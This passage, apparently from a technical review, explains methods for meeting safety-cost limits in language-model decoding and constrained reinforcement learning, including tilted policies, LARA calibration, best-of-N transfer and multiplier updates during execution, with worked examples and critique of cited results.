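Swapping a scorer took 0.05 milliseconds, but writing was slow. Swiss-Knife produced 2.1 tokens per second, against 24.5 for the base model alone.

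A poor match between the base model and the weight can also limit steering. Xie and colleagues varied the strength of token guidance on three fixed base models in a summarization task that traded faithfulness against general quality. Each base model's results stayed in a small cluster, because guidance can only reweight the base model's candidate tokens. When they instead built a new base model for each weight by averaging the parameters of specialist models, they got a much wider and better frontier. This method requires training the specialists first.

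### The best policy for a given weight

All these methods leave open which weight meets a given cost limit. To answer this, Chittepu and colleagues start from the policy that guidance and best-of-N are trying to imitate. Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives answer y to some prompt. For a fixed λ, the task is to find the distribution q over answers that maximises:

F(q) = Σ q(y) [r(y) − λc(y)] − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

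The second sum is the KL divergence between q and p, which is zero when they are identical and grows as q moves away from p. The strength β sets the charge for moving. The solution has the same form as the best planner in TORA, now written with its normalising constant Z:

π_λ(y) = p(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of the numerators over all answers. This is an exponentially tilted version of the base distribution.

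The proof is short. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r − λc = β[log π_λ − log p + log Z]. Substituting this into F makes the terms in log p cancel, which leaves:

F(q) = β log Z − β KL(q, π_λ)

The first term does not depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals π_λ. The tilted policy π_λ is therefore the unique optimum, even at the optimal weight.

The tilted policy also changes smoothly with λ. For two answers y and y′, the logarithm of their odds is:

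log(p(y)/p(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β − λ(c(y) − c(y′))/β

When two answers differ in harm, the log-odds of the policy choosing the less harmful one are linear in λ, so the policy does not switch suddenly at any weight. Raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the less harmful answer by e^(Δc/β), where Δc is the difference in cost between the two answers.

The three-action problem shows the difference. If the base model chooses safe, middle and fast with equal probability and β = 1, the tilted probabilities are proportional to 1, exp(4 − 5λ) and exp(10 − 10λ), respectively.

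| Weight λ | Safe | Middle | Fast | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 3% | 96% | 9.76 | 9.79 |
| 0.9 | 23% | 14% | 63% | 6.85 | 6.99 |
| 0.952 | 32% | 15% | 52% | 5.85 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% | 4.84 | 5.00 |
| 1.1 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 2.87 | 3.01 |
| 2 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.005% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the earlier sweep, no weight other than 1 gave a cost between 0 and 10. Now the cost passes through every value in between, and a weight of about 0.952 gives a cost almost exactly at the limit of 6.

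The tilted policy's reward is 5.85, a little less than the 6 from the 60% mixture of fast and safe. The mixture never picks middle, so it is further from the base model. After subtracting the KL penalty, the tilted policy scores about 5.74 and the mixture about 5.57.

How smoothly the cost changes with λ depends on β. At β = 0.1, the cost drops from 8.8 to 1.2 as λ goes from 0.98 to 1.02, and as β approaches zero the jump returns.

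### Finding the weight on calibration prompts

Since the best policy for each weight has a formula, the developer no longer needs to search over policies. Putting the formula into the Lagrangian and averaging over prompts x gives a dual function of one number:

g(λ) = λd + β E_x[log E_y exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)]

The inner average is over answers from the base model. The weight λ* that minimises g is the one the developer wants, provided some policy with a finite KL penalty keeps the safety cost strictly below the limit. The KL penalty makes g smooth, unlike the dual function of the three-action problem, which had a kink at λ = 1.

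As before, the slope of the dual function is the limit minus the expected cost, here that of the tilted policy:

g′(λ) = d − E[c]

At the minimum the slope is zero, so the cost equals the limit, unless λ = 0 already meets it. The curvature is:

g″(λ) = (1/β) E_x[Var(c)]

Var(c) is the variance of the cost among the tilted policy's answers to one prompt. The formula gives the rate at which the expected cost falls as λ rises. In the example at λ = 0.952, the variance is about 20, so raising λ by 0.01 lowers the expected cost by about 0.2. If every answer to a prompt were equally harmful, the variance would be zero and changing λ would not affect the expected cost.

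LARA estimates all this from one batch of answers.

1. The base model writes K answers to each calibration prompt, and the two scoring models give each answer a reward and a cost.
2. For a trial value of λ, the algorithm weights each answer by exp((r − λc)/β), takes the weighted average cost for each prompt, and averages over prompts.
3. The algorithm halves the search interval, keeping the upper half if this estimate is above the limit and the lower half otherwise, and repeats.

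The base model generates no new answers during the search, because each trial only reweights the stored ones. In the three-action problem, a search between 0 and 2 tries the weights 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875. Their costs are 5.00, 9.79, 8.86, 7.40, 6.29 and 5.66, so after six steps the weight must lie between 0.9375 and 0.96875. Twenty steps would narrow the interval to less than two millionths.

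Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. To be cautious, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set and took the 97.5th percentile of the resulting weights. This took about two minutes, not counting the time to write and score the answers.

### How accurate is the estimate?

Chittepu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in λ. Suppose rewards lie between −R and R, costs lie between −C and C, the search covers weights from 0 to Λ, and the curvature is at least μ throughout. With M prompts and K answers each, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate differs from the true λ* by at most ε/μ, where:

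ε = 2C √(2 log(2(M + 1)/δ)/M) + C²Λ/(βM) + (C/√K)(e^A + e^(2A)/2)

A = 2(R + ΛC)/β

The true λ* must also be more than ε/μ away from both ends of the search interval. The first two terms shrink with more prompts, and the third shrinks with more answers per prompt.

The exponentials make the third term very large even for modest values, such as R = C = 1, Λ = 2, β = 1 and δ = 0.05. With these values and 2,000 prompts, the first two terms add up to about 0.21. With 20 answers per prompt, the third is about 18,000, even though the error in an estimated cost between −1 and 1 can't exceed 2. Reducing the third term to 0.1 would take about 670 billion answers per prompt.

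The bound therefore proves that the estimate approaches the right weight as both numbers grow, but not that 20 answers per prompt are enough. It describes a worst case in which one rare answer can outweigh thousands of others, and real scores may be far less extreme. Resampling the prompts shows how much the weight depends on which prompts the developer chose, but it can't reveal an error caused by having only 20 answers to each.

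### Does the calibrated weight carry over to best-of-N?

Chittepu and colleagues say the calibrated weight has an exact interpretation for methods that sample whole answers, "such as Best-of-N reranking". The theory supports this only for methods that sample from the tilted policy. Best-of-N does not, because it always returns the highest-scoring answer, no matter how small its lead over the others.

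The three-action problem shows how large the gap can be. At the calibrated weight of 0.952, fast scores 0.48, safe scores 0 and middle scores −0.76. Best-of-N therefore returns fast whenever it appears among the N draws, which happens with probability 1 − (2/3)^N. With two draws, the expected cost is 6.1, close to the limit of 6. With 20 draws, fast almost always appears and the expected cost is almost 10. The distance from the base model depends on β for the tilted policy and on N for best-of-N, and the theory gives no rule for matching N to β.

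Chittepu and colleagues advise making N at least as large as the number of answers per calibration prompt, because a smaller N keeps best-of-N closer to the base model than assumed in calibration. The example suggests that a larger N is not always safer, because more draws raise the expected score r − λc but can do so by raising both reward and cost.

The transfer is better justified when the two numbers are equal, and both were 20 in the experiments. If β is small compared with the differences between scores, the weights exp((r − λc)/β) are concentrated almost entirely on the highest-scoring of the 20 stored answers, so the calibration estimates the cost of best-of-20 itself. The paper gives no value for β, so it is unclear how far this applies to its results.

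Chittepu and colleagues got encouraging results on Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, when they calibrated λ for a series of limits and measured the average safety cost of best-of-20.

| Cost limit | Calibrated λ | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |

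Best-of-20 met every limit in the table, though a stricter limit of −5 was infeasible. The calibrated weights were somewhat too high, and for limits from −3.50 to −4.25 the cost was about 0.13 lower than necessary. Interpolating between the rows suggests that a weight of about 0.42 would have met the limit of −4, so the calibrated weight of 0.605 is not quite the boundary that the theory describes. The cause may be the cautious choice of the 97.5th percentile, the mismatch between best-of-N and the tilted policy, or both.

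A developer who intends to use best-of-N could avoid the question by calibrating λ directly for that method. For each trial λ, the algorithm would pick the highest-scoring of the 20 stored answers to each prompt and average the costs of the chosen answers. By the same argument as for exact sweeps, the cost of the answer chosen from a fixed set never rises as λ increases, so the halving search still works and needs no β. The cost for a single prompt changes in jumps, but the average over thousands of prompts should change in small steps because they switch answers at different weights.

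### Why token-by-token guidance is only a heuristic

The tilted policy assigns probabilities to complete answers. Sampling from it exactly, one token at a time, requires multiplying each candidate token's base probability by the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the base model's possible completions after that token. This average is infeasible to compute for real text, so guidance methods replace it with a score for the unfinished answer.

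Even a perfect forecast of the expected final score can lead to the wrong token probabilities. Suppose β = 1 and two tokens are equally likely under the base model. After the first, half of the possible endings score 0 and half score 4. After the second, every ending scores 3. The correct factor is (e⁰ + e⁴)/2, or about 27.8, for the first token and e³, or about 20.1, for the second, so the tilted policy gives the first token a higher probability. Using the expected final score instead gives factors of e² and e³, which makes the second token more likely.

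The methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested also differ in how they obtain the score. ARGS scores fragments with a reward model trained only on complete answers. PARGS uses a reward model trained on fragments, under the assumption that if people preferred one complete answer to another, every fragment of it is better too. CD-Q trains a network to predict the expected final score, and it performed best of the three. Chittepu and colleagues accept that with such methods the calibrated λ is a sensible setting but does not guarantee that the limit is met. They attribute the approximation to the guidance methods, not to LARA.

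### Results on two small models

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B after standard instruction tuning. They trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a data set in which people compared answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They set a lower cost limit for Llama (−4) than for Qwen (0.8) because Llama's average cost was already low.

These limits are hard to interpret as levels of harm. Chittepu and colleagues describe a cost model trained on comparisons, without the separate safety labels that gave a cost of zero its meaning in Safe RLHF. A limit of −4 therefore specifies how the model's answers should compare with other answers, but doesn't establish whether those answers are acceptable.

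For the main comparison, two other models, also trained to score helpfulness and harm, rated Llama's answers to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts. Best-of-20 ran separately with weights of 0, 0.6 (the calibrated value) and 2.0. A weight of 0 produced highly harmful answers. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the answers only marginally less harmful.

At a weight of 0.6, best-of-20 had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which trains the model on comparisons without reinforcement learning, and about as harmless. The guidance methods were more harmless than the unsteered model but less helpful, even though the reward model was supposed to add helpfulness.

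Safe RLHF, which uses Lagrangian training, had the best trade-off. This fits the idea that choosing among a model's answers achieves less than changing how it writes them. However, the comparison covers one small model, and Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own versions of SafeDPO and CD-Q because neither had public code.

The calibrated weight for Qwen was 2.0, more than three times Llama's, so a weight that suits one model can't simply be reused on another. The Qwen evaluation was smaller, with 256 prompts. The calibrated weight also met the limit on Llama-3.1-8B, but that is still a small model by current standards.

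### Why GPT's ratings hardly moved

Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same Llama answers from 1 to 10. Safe RLHF again came first, and best-of-20 was about level with SafeDPO. For best-of-20, both ratings were almost the same at weights of 0, 0.6 and 2.0, so if the ratings are right, calibrating the weight made little difference.

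Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT's ratings merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one quality. Across all methods and weights, its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the two scoring models. Ratings of general quality would barely change if a method traded helpfulness for harmlessness, so they recommend relying on the scoring models to judge the trade-off.

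The explanation is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it. They pool very different methods, and a method that generates poor text may deserve low ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness. That alone could produce a high correlation, even if GPT's ratings distinguish harm from unhelpfulness when it compares two fluent answers. GPT's harmlessness ratings also rose with λ for all three guidance methods, so they do reflect some changes in harm. The ratings for best-of-20 may have stayed flat partly because its answers changed little.

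The scoring models aren't fully independent judges either. They come from the group behind Safe RLHF and BeaverTails, and best-of-20 selected its answers with models trained on BeaverTails. If both sets of models make the same mistakes, answers could score better without becoming less harmful to a reader. Human ratings of the answers to the same prompts at weights of 0 and 2.0 would show which judge is more accurate.

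## When can no fixed weight meet several limits at once?

LARA needs to find only one weight because it enforces only one limit. In a finite problem with a single limit, a large enough weight always produces a feasible policy if one exists. With two or more limits, there may be no set of fixed weights that reliably produces a feasible policy, even when one exists.

### Two actions and two limits

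Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that earn the same reward. Each action has a different kind of cost, such as wear on the left or right motor, and neither cost may average more than 0.6.

| Action | Reward | First cost | Second cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With weights λ₁ and λ₂ on the two costs, A scores 1 − λ₁ and B scores 1 − λ₂. If λ₁ is larger, the agent always takes B and its second cost is 1. If λ₂ is larger, it always takes A and its first cost is 1. Both cases break a limit. Taking each action half the time meets both limits, with average costs of 0.5 and 0.5. At equal weights, this mix is optimal, but so is every other policy, including always taking A.

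Raising both weights doesn't help, because a policy can make up for breaking one limit by staying far below the other. A policy that always takes A exceeds the first limit by 0.4 but is 0.6 below the second, so at equal weights it is 0.2 below in total. The 50/50 mix is 0.1 below each limit, which is also 0.2 in total.

The problem disappears if the agent can also idle, with no reward and no cost. Weights above 1 then make idling the best choice, which meets both limits. More generally, if costs are never negative and some policy incurs none of them, large enough weights meet any set of positive limits. Fixed weights are therefore most likely to fail where avoiding one cost means incurring another, or where the agent has duties it would neglect by idling.

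Even when idling is allowed, using fixed weights can lose most of the attainable reward. If the limits are 0.4 instead of 0.6, the best policy takes A and B 40% of the time each and idles 20% of the time, for an average reward of 0.8. Unless the weights make the top-scoring actions tie, the resulting policy either breaks a limit or always idles and earns no reward.

### A patrol that no weighted reward can produce

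*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, gives an example called the monitoring problem. An agent moves between three locations, R0, R1 and R2. From R0 it must go to R1 or R2, and from either of those it can stay or return to R0. Its goal is to spend as much time as possible in R0, but it must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. Each requirement is equivalent to a cost limit, because spending at least a third of the time in a region is the same as spending at most two thirds of it elsewhere.

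A simple random policy solves the problem. If the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability in every location, it spends a third of its time in each. No feasible policy can spend more than a third of its time in R0, because it must spend at least two thirds in R1 and R2 combined.

Suppose a designer tries to get this behaviour from a weighted reward that gives 1 for each step in R0, λ₁ for each step in R1 and λ₂ for each step in R2.

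| Weights | Best behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Return to R0 every other step | R1 and R2 share half the time, so at least one gets a quarter or less |
| One above 1 and above the other | Stay in the region with the higher weight | The other region gets no time |
| Equal and above 1 | Stay in R1 or stay in R2 | R0 gets no time, and each run covers only one region |
| One equal to 1, the other lower | Divide time in any way between R0 and the region with weight 1 | The other region gets no time |
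| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Every policy scores the same |

The solution is among the best policies only when both weights are 1. At those weights, the agent earns 1 at every step wherever it is, so it can't use the weighted reward to choose where to go.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue from this example that constraints can express tasks that no fixed weighting of rewards can. They also argue that dual methods, which adjust the weights during training, do not in general converge to an optimal policy. The second claim follows from the first, because each policy a dual method trains is the best one for some set of weights.

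Both claims depend on whether several policies tie for best at the optimal multipliers. If only one policy is best, it solves the constrained problem, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues say that the policies of a dual method then approach it. They use the monitoring problem to show that finding the optimal multipliers may not be enough, even when the duality gap is zero, although an earlier passage in their paper, taken alone, seems to imply that it is.

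They also ran a standard primal-dual method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 rollouts of ten steps each. Near the end of training, the policy was still jumping between staying in R1 and leaving immediately. The multiplier for R1 passed 1 at about rollout 382,000, but the policy switched only at about rollout 390,000 because it had to relearn what to do at the new weights. Averaged over the run, the time spent in each region was right, but no single policy from the run solved the task.

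### Updating the multipliers during execution

They accept the switching and make it fast. They train one policy that takes the multipliers as an input, much as other weight-conditioned agents take a weight. During training, they draw the multipliers at random instead of using an update rule. After training, they keep the policy's parameters frozen and set every multiplier to zero. The agent then repeats two steps.

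1. It acts for a block of T₀ steps with the current multipliers as input.
2. For each cost i, it compares the average cost over the block with the limit and sets λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ + η(average cost i − dᵢ)).

The update rule is the same as in Lagrangian training, but here the agent uses it to choose among behaviours it has already learned. In the two-action example, with η = 1, one action per block and the first tie broken in favour of A, the agent does the following.

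| Step | Multipliers | Action | Costs | New multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | A | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| 2 | (0.4, 0) | B | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) |
| 3 | (0, 0.4) | A | (1, 0) | (0.4, 0) |
| 4 | (0.4, 0) | B | (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) |

The multipliers alternate between (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), the actions alternate with them, and each cost averages 0.5. Neither pair of multipliers would meet both limits if the agent kept it fixed.

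The operator can also change the limits without retraining. Subtracting λᵢdᵢ during training would shift every policy's score by the same amount, so the limits don't affect what the agent learns and matter only in the update rule. If the operator changes the limits to 0.7 and 0.4, the same frozen policy settles into the cycle A, B, A, A, B, with average costs of 0.6 and 0.4. This works as long as the multipliers stay within the range used in training.

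Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret the multipliers as a memory. Each multiplier equals η times the accumulated excess over its limit, counted in blocks, unless the cut-off at zero takes effect. In the monitoring problem, the agent stays in a region only once that region's multiplier passes 1, so it must first fall 1/η blocks behind on its monitoring there. That is two blocks when η = 0.5 and a hundred when η = 0.01, unless the operator starts the multipliers closer to 1.

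*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the method to groups of agents. Each agent keeps its own copy of the multipliers, and the copies provably stay close to each other. The analysis assumes that behaviour changes only gradually with the multipliers. A smooth neural network satisfies this assumption, but the exact best policy in the two-action example does not, because it jumps from A to B.

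### What the theorem guarantees

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that some policy meets every limit with slack, that the gap between cost and limit never exceeds a constant B, and that the average cost over a block is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. They also take for granted that the agent always acts on a policy that is best for its current multipliers. They prove that, under these conditions, the long-run average of every cost is within its limit with probability one, and the expected average reward is at most ηB²/2 below the best attainable.

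The proof of the reward bound takes only a few lines. Let g be the list of slacks dᵢ − (average cost i) over one block, and let λ·g be the sum of each multiplier times its slack. One update changes the squared length of the multiplier vector by at most:

η²|g|² − 2ηλ·g

The squared length of λ cannot be negative, so over a long run the average of λ·g is at most ηB²/2, where B is the maximum length of g. Each policy maximizes expected reward plus λ·g for its multipliers, so this sum is at least P*, the best feasible reward. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives an average reward of at least P* − ηB²/2.

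In this argument B bounds the length of the whole vector, but in the theorem it bounds each component, so with m limits it is safer to read the bound as ηmB²/2. For the monitoring problem, the longest vector has components 2/3 and −1/3, and its squared length is 5/9. The agent's reward could therefore fall short of the attainable 0.33 by up to 0.14 at η = 0.5, and by at most 0.003 at η = 0.01. A small step size brings the reward close to the best attainable but delays the first correction.

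The assumption of an unbiased estimate is hard to meet exactly, because each block starts where the previous one ended and the estimate from a short block depends on that starting point. Another version of the theorem instead requires the blocks to be long enough.

In a larger test, an agent moved around a square with four regions and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. But the requirements took up only half of the agent's time. The agent also had no other reward to maximise, so the test doesn't measure how much reward the method gives up.

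The theorem describes the limit of an infinitely long run. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, give a bound for a finite one. They put the accumulated violation z into the state instead of a multiplier, and charge the agent for any increase in a potential Φ(z):

Φ(z) = 0 for z ≤ 0, Λz²/(2W) for 0 < z ≤ W, and Λ(z − W/2) for z > W

One more unit of violation then adds a penalty of about Λz/W, up to a maximum of Λ. With Λ = 2 and W = 100, this penalty is about 0.5 at z = 25 and 2 once z is above 100. It rises with past violations, as a multiplier does, but since z is part of the state, the agent can plan for how its own actions will change the penalty.

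Yu and colleagues prove that after T steps, both the total violation and the total reward lost are at most of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The averages per step therefore shrink at least as fast as 1/√T, so making them ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many steps. The proof covers finite problems with one constraint in which the agent knows the reward and cost functions and has to learn only how actions change the state. Under this scheme, staying below the limit can also offset later violations. If z is −50, the next 50 units of violation add no penalty. The multiplier rule limits this offsetting because it cuts the multiplier off at zero.

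### Mixing policies from a library

A developer who already has the policies from a weight sweep can mix them, as with one limit, but the right proportions are no longer obvious. Suppose policy i has return Rᵢ and costs Cᵢⱼ, and let pᵢ be the probability of using it. The best mixture solves a linear program:

maximise Σᵢ pᵢRᵢ subject to Σᵢ pᵢCᵢⱼ ≤ dⱼ for every limit j, with pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

For the agent that can take A, take B or idle under limits of 0.4, the program returns the 40/40/20 mixture. As with one limit, the agent draws a policy at the start and follows it throughout. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) uses the same procedure. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* (2019) uses such mixtures for a wider class of requirements, in which the long-term measurements must lie in a convex set. One of its examples limits both route length and the chance of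 hitting a rock, and also requires the agent to visit all states about equally often.

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves that, in its sensor problem, the mixture needs at most r + 1 deterministic policies, where r is the number of dimensions spanned by the limits that bind at the optimum. With two binding limits, that is at most three policies, as in the 40/40/20 mixture.

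The library from which the program chooses may have to be far larger than the mixture it produces. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) defines a convex coverage set as a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible weighting. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) proves that such a library needs one policy for every corner of the attainable set, and that the number of corners can grow exponentially. Suppose a route has ten stages, each with its own cost limit, and at each stage the agent can earn a reward of 1 for a cost of 1. The best policy takes the reward at every stage whose weight is below 1. Each of the 1,024 combinations of stages is therefore the only best policy for some set of weights, although an optimal mixture needs at most 11 of them. A grid search is even more wasteful, since trying 25 weights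 for each of just three limits takes 15,625 training runs.

Developers can avoid most of this by adding policies only as they need them. Solving the linear program for a small library also gives a dual variable for each limit. The developer uses these dual variables as weights to train a new policy and adds it to the library. If the new policy scores no better under these weights than the policies already in the mixture, no other policy would improve the mixture.

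*Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* uses a related loop that needs no linear program. Each round finds the best policy for the current multipliers and adds it to an equally weighted average of all the policies so far. The loop ends when upper and lower bounds on the Lagrangian are within a set tolerance of each other.

Mixing at the start suits tasks with many short episodes, but it works badly for a task that never restarts. An agent that draws "always A" once and then runs for a year has a first cost of 1 for the whole year, even though its expected cost before the draw was 0.5. Updating the multipliers during execution corrects the average within each run, so the theorem's guarantee holds for almost every individual run.

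Finding a good policy is much harder if the operator forbids randomisation altogether. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) reports that this problem becomes "provably inapproximable" once there is more than one constraint of the kinds it studies, meaning that no efficient method can guarantee even a nearly optimal answer in every case.

### A penalty that breaks the tie

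Developers can also change the objective so that only one policy is best. As with the tilted policy for language models, a KL penalty of strength β does this. If the base policy takes A and B equally often, the best policy in the two-action example takes A with probability:

p(A) = 1/(1 + exp((λ₁ − λ₂)/β))

At equal weights, p(A) is exactly one half, and no other policy ties with this one. The policy meets both limits whenever p(A) is between 0.4 and 0.6, so the weights may differ by up to 0.41β. At β = 1, a developer can easily find such weights. At β = 0.01, the weights can differ by at most 0.004, which is almost as strict as requiring them to be equal.

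Even with the penalty, the developer still has to search for the weights. If the base policy takes A 90% of the time, equal weights leave that share at 90%, which breaks the first limit. To meet both limits, λ₁ must exceed λ₂ by between 1.79β and 2.60β.

An entropy bonus, which rewards randomness in the policy, solves the monitoring problem at weights of (1, 1). Every policy earns the same weighted reward at those weights, so the best policy is the one with the largest bonus, which chooses each move with equal probability. This works because the agent's duties happen to require an even split. If the agent had to spend 40% of its time in R1 and 30% in R2, it would need other weights.

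The regularised method of Ding and colleagues adds such a bonus and updates the multiplier at the same time. They analyse a single constraint but say that their algorithms and convergence theory extend readily to several. The method produces one fixed policy that needs no further adjustment in deployment.

The costs of a fixed random policy vary by chance, so it can still break a limit. An agent that picks A or B with equal probability at every step breaks one of the 0.6 limits in about 3.5% of 100-step runs. The agent that alternates under updated multipliers takes each action exactly 50 times in those 100 steps.

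### A multiplier that adapts to an unfamiliar task

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) combines a penalty of this kind with a multiplier that changes during deployment. Its agent, like the SCARED agent of Moeini and colleagues, learns an unfamiliar task from its own history. It builds on Safe AD, the comparison agent in the SCARED tests, which imitated recorded learning histories. Here the histories come from a teacher that searches for the hidden task and then exploits what it finds, within a cost budget.

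Their addition, A-Lag, has an extra output that predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The agent multiplies each action's probability by exp(−λĉ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. It starts with λ = 0 and updates it after every episode:

λ ← λ + η(episode cost − budget)/B_max, kept between 0 and λ_max

B_max is the largest budget used in training. Kwon and colleagues set η equal to λ_max, so an episode that exceeds its budget by half of B_max raises λ by half of λ_max. To choose λ_max for each environment, they swept the weight on the training tasks and took the largest value up to which the final return stayed above 75% of its level at λ = 0.

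A-Lag had a lower average cost than Safe AD in all five test environments, but also a lower final return in four of them. Its return was 18% lower in Ant, where a four-legged robot runs under a hidden speed limit, and 5 to 7% lower in the other three. Kwon and colleagues also report how often each agent exceeded its budget and by how much. In the two running tasks, the comparison between the agents depended on which of these two measures was used.

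| Measure | Ant, Safe AD | Ant, A-Lag | HalfCheetah, Safe AD | HalfCheetah, A-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes over budget | 35.6% | 18.4% | 12.3% | 15.8% |
| Average excess in those episodes | 6 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Average excess over all episodes | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

In Ant, A-Lag exceeded its budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much each time. An operator who wants fewer episodes over budget would prefer A-Lag, but the total excess was about the same for both methods.

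The multiplier explains only part of these results. Even with λ held at zero, A-Lag exceeded its budget in only 21.0% of Ant episodes. Letting λ adapt lowered this to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. In all five environments, the adaptive multiplier lowered the share of episodes over budget compared with λ = 0, and it lowered the average cost in all but Ant.

A-Lag is also not guaranteed to meet the budget. The cost output predicts only one step ahead, so the agent gets no warning about an action that is harmless now but leads to high safety costs later. Deployments lasted 10 to 50 episodes, which leaves little time for a long-run average to settle, and the agent faced no penalty during the first episode. The method handles one budget and would need a separate cost output and multiplier for each additional one.

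### Wear, congestion and irreversible harm

The guarantees for multipliers updated during execution apply to long-run averages, so they don't suit every kind of harm. In the two-action example, every step incurs a full unit of one cost or the other. If the costs are wear on two motors, alternating is sensible, because the motors can share the load and a technician can replace either. But if a unit of cost is a serious injury, an average of 0.5 for each cost means that someone is hurt at every step, and the designer has to find a third action for the agent.

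The update rule also reacts only to costs that have already occurred. A multiplier that starts at zero rises only after the first violation, which is too late if that violation is a collision that destroys the robot.

The agent must also be able to measure its costs in deployment. A sensor can count motor revolutions or passing cars, but a language model can't observe whether its answer later helped someone cause harm. Measurement errors are dangerous because the update rule treats unrecorded cost as slack. Suppose the sensor for the first cost records only half of it. Always taking A then has a recorded cost of 0.5, within the limit of 0.6, so both multipliers stay at zero and the agent may take A forever at a true cost of 1.

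An agent can meet stricter limits if it tracks its accumulated cost in another way. In *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) add the cost so far to the state. If a run's total cost exceeds the limit, the agent loses λ times that total in reward. They prove that with an infinite λ, the best policy stays within the limit on every run.

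A finite λ can cap the probability of exceeding the limit. Suppose the best return is 100 without a limit and 80 for a policy that never exceeds a limit of 25. A penalty of λ = (100 − 80)/(0.01 × 25) = 80 is then enough to keep the share of runs over the limit below 1%. This holds only if some policy always stays within the limit and training finds the best policy for the penalised reward.

Another option is to set a separate limit for every state. A neural network then has to supply a multiplier for each state. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the standard update rule makes such a network oscillate severely, because an overshoot in one state spreads to the states around it. Their augmented Lagrangian method stabilised training and, in their experiments, beat earlier methods on both safety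 and return.

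## Why can an inference-time sweep miss a safe policy, or pass an unsafe one?

Even with a single cost limit, a sweep can fail to find a safe policy. The frozen system may be unable to produce safe enough behaviour, the developer may try the wrong weights, or the critics may misjudge cost. A sweep can also approve a policy whose true cost is over the limit, and each extra candidate the developer tries makes this more likely.

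### The lowest cost within reach

When the weight on cost is large enough, best-of-N returns the lowest-cost answer in each batch. These answers' average cost over prompts is the lowest that any weight can reach, so if it is above the limit, no weight can meet the limit.

Suppose 2% of the base model's answers to a prompt are safe and cost 0, while the rest cost 1. Twenty draws contain at least one safe answer only 33% of the time (1 − 0.98^20), so the expected cost is at least 0.67 at every weight. Meeting a limit of 0.5 takes 35 draws, and finding a safe answer 95% of the time takes 149. Best-of-N can make any kind of answer at most N times as likely as it is under the base model. However, the limit usually applies to the average cost over prompts. If only one prompt in ten is this hard and the others always yield a safe answer, the lowest average cost reachable with twenty draws is 0.067.

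In the theory behind LARA, which calibrates the weight from a cost limit, the tilted policy can shift almost all its probability to an answer that the base model gives once in a million tries. In practice, a batch of 20 will almost never contain that answer. Sampling settings can also rule answers out. In their LARA experiments, Chittepu and colleagues drew each token from the 50 most likely, so an answer that needed a less likely token could never appear.

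The table shows how much each increase in the calibrated weight lowered the measured cost for Llama-3.2-3B near its lowest reachable cost. A limit of −4.50 was feasible, but −5.00 was not.

| Limit tightened | Weight raised | Fall in cost | Fall per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 to −3.50 | 0 to 0.066 | 0.138 | 2.1 |
| −3.50 to −3.75 | 0.066 to 0.266 | 0.246 | 1.2 |
| −3.75 to −4.00 | 0.266 to 0.605 | 0.244 | 0.72 |
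| −4.00 to −4.25 | 0.605 to 1.662 | 0.245 | 0.23 |
| −4.25 to −4.50 | 1.662 to 17.373 | 0.143 | 0.009 |

In the last row, a tenfold increase in the weight lowered the cost by only 0.143, to −4.519, so the lowest reachable cost is probably just below that.

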